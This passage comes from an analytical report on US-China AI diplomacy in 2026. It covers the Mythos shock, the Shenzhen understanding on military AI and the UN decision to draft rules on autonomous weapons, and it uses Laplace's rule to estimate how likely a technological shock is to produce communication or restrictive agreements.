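Better evidence could distinguish between the explanations. A draft agenda for the Beijing summit from before April 7 would be especially useful, because if it already included AI safety, Mythos would deserve much less credit. Chinese records would matter even more, since the public explanations of how AI reached the agenda come mainly from American officials and outside analysts. Interviews with He Lifeng's staff might reveal whether Beijing feared Mythos, wanted to please Trump or hoped to weaken the chip controls.

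Another test will come if the trade truce, which the two-month extension carries to about January 2027, breaks down. If the AI channel survives, it must depend on something other than the thaw. If a new tariff dispute stops the AI talks immediately, they were probably an add-on to trade diplomacy. That would not be surprising, because China suspended military contacts during earlier disputes over other issues.

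### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On November 21, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

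No single shock explains this decision. Drones had become steadily more autonomous during the war in Ukraine, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called earlier in November for a ban on autonomous weapons, as Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reports. Minab may have added urgency. But the talks began long before any of these events, so the decision is better evidence that persistent negotiation leads to agreements than that crises do.

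The decision also illustrates how slowly restrictive agreements move when many states must consent. Thirteen years of discussion produced permission to draft rules, which is still the lowest stage of agreement. If the experts finish on time, they will have a text in late 2028. Governments would then have to accept it, and states that wanted binding rules would have to ratify them, possibly after 2030.

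The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. China was publicly more supportive of international rule-making. In a joint statement with the Netherlands in November, it backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's report *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Washington prefers bilateral talks and Beijing prefers the UN, so each government could end up supporting rules in the setting where the other is least willing to accept them.

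By comparison, the United States and China moved quickly, going from agreeing to hold a dialogue to agreeing on an incident channel in about four months. They could do so because only two governments had to consent, neither had to give up a weapon, and they postponed the difficult definitions.

### Consequences for the response probability

Mythos can now join the nine historical events in the rough count of how often shocks led to agreements. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether an agreement must be a signed text. Washington and Beijing published matching statements in September and did not sign an AI agreement. A count that accepts this should also accept the informal testing pause after Sputnik and the non-binding plan after Fukushima. With Laplace's rule, the estimates are:

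| What counts | Nine historical events | With Mythos added |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreement, signed texts only | 36% | 33% |
| Any agreement, including unsigned arrangements | 55% | 58% |
| Restrictive agreement, signed texts only | 18% | 17% |
| Restrictive agreement, including unsigned arrangements | 27% | 33% |

The final figure makes two generous assumptions, that the Shenzhen understanding is a restrictive agreement and that it followed from Mythos. Adding the new case changes no estimate by more than about six percentage points, but the estimate for an agreement of any kind changes by 25 points depending on whether unsigned arrangements count.

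The count also makes it too easy for an agreement to qualify as a response to a shock. DeepSeek's release of R1 came 20 months before the Washington summit, so with a five-year deadline the incident channel would also count as a response to R1, though almost nobody believes that R1 caused it. A response probability taken from such a count is the chance that an agreement follows a shock, whether or not the shock caused it.

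For communication agreements, that chance now looks better than even while relations remain good. The US and China reached two such agreements within six months of Mythos, despite an intense technological rivalry. A shock accounts for only part of that chance, because governments that met four times in a year might well have agreed to talk about AI anyway.

Relations may not stay this good until 2030. Suppose that a shock has a 70% chance of leading to a communication agreement when relations are good and a 20% chance when they are bad, and that good and bad relations are equally likely when the shock comes. The response probability is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 45%. These inputs are illustrative, but the different outcomes of the Hainan collision and the 2014 near miss suggest that the state of relations could easily matter more than the size of the shock.

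The US and China have already promised a dialogue and a channel, so the next shock may only push them to define what counts as an incident, name the officials responsible and test the connection. Those steps would make the channel far more useful, but a forecaster who counts only new agreements would miss them.

The events of 2026 are much less encouraging for restrictive agreements. Within eight months, Mythos, the break-ins and the mathematical results showed abilities few people had expected, and the American president responded by refusing to slow down. On November 20 Bessent said there was "no turning back" and that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Chan considers a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

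A written version of the Shenzhen understanding is the restrictive agreement that would be easiest to reach. Both presidents reportedly already accept what it would require of their armed forces, and an accident with an autonomous weapon could push them to finish a text. It would not limit what any company may train, and Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

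None of the ten events offers a precedent for a cap on training, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. The refusals of 2026 are a reason to estimate a lower probability after a shock similar to Mythos. They are a weaker guide to what would follow an event far more frightening to Washington or Beijing than anything AI did in 2026, because governments can change their minds, as the Soviet Union did about a limited test ban after the Cuban Missile Crisis.
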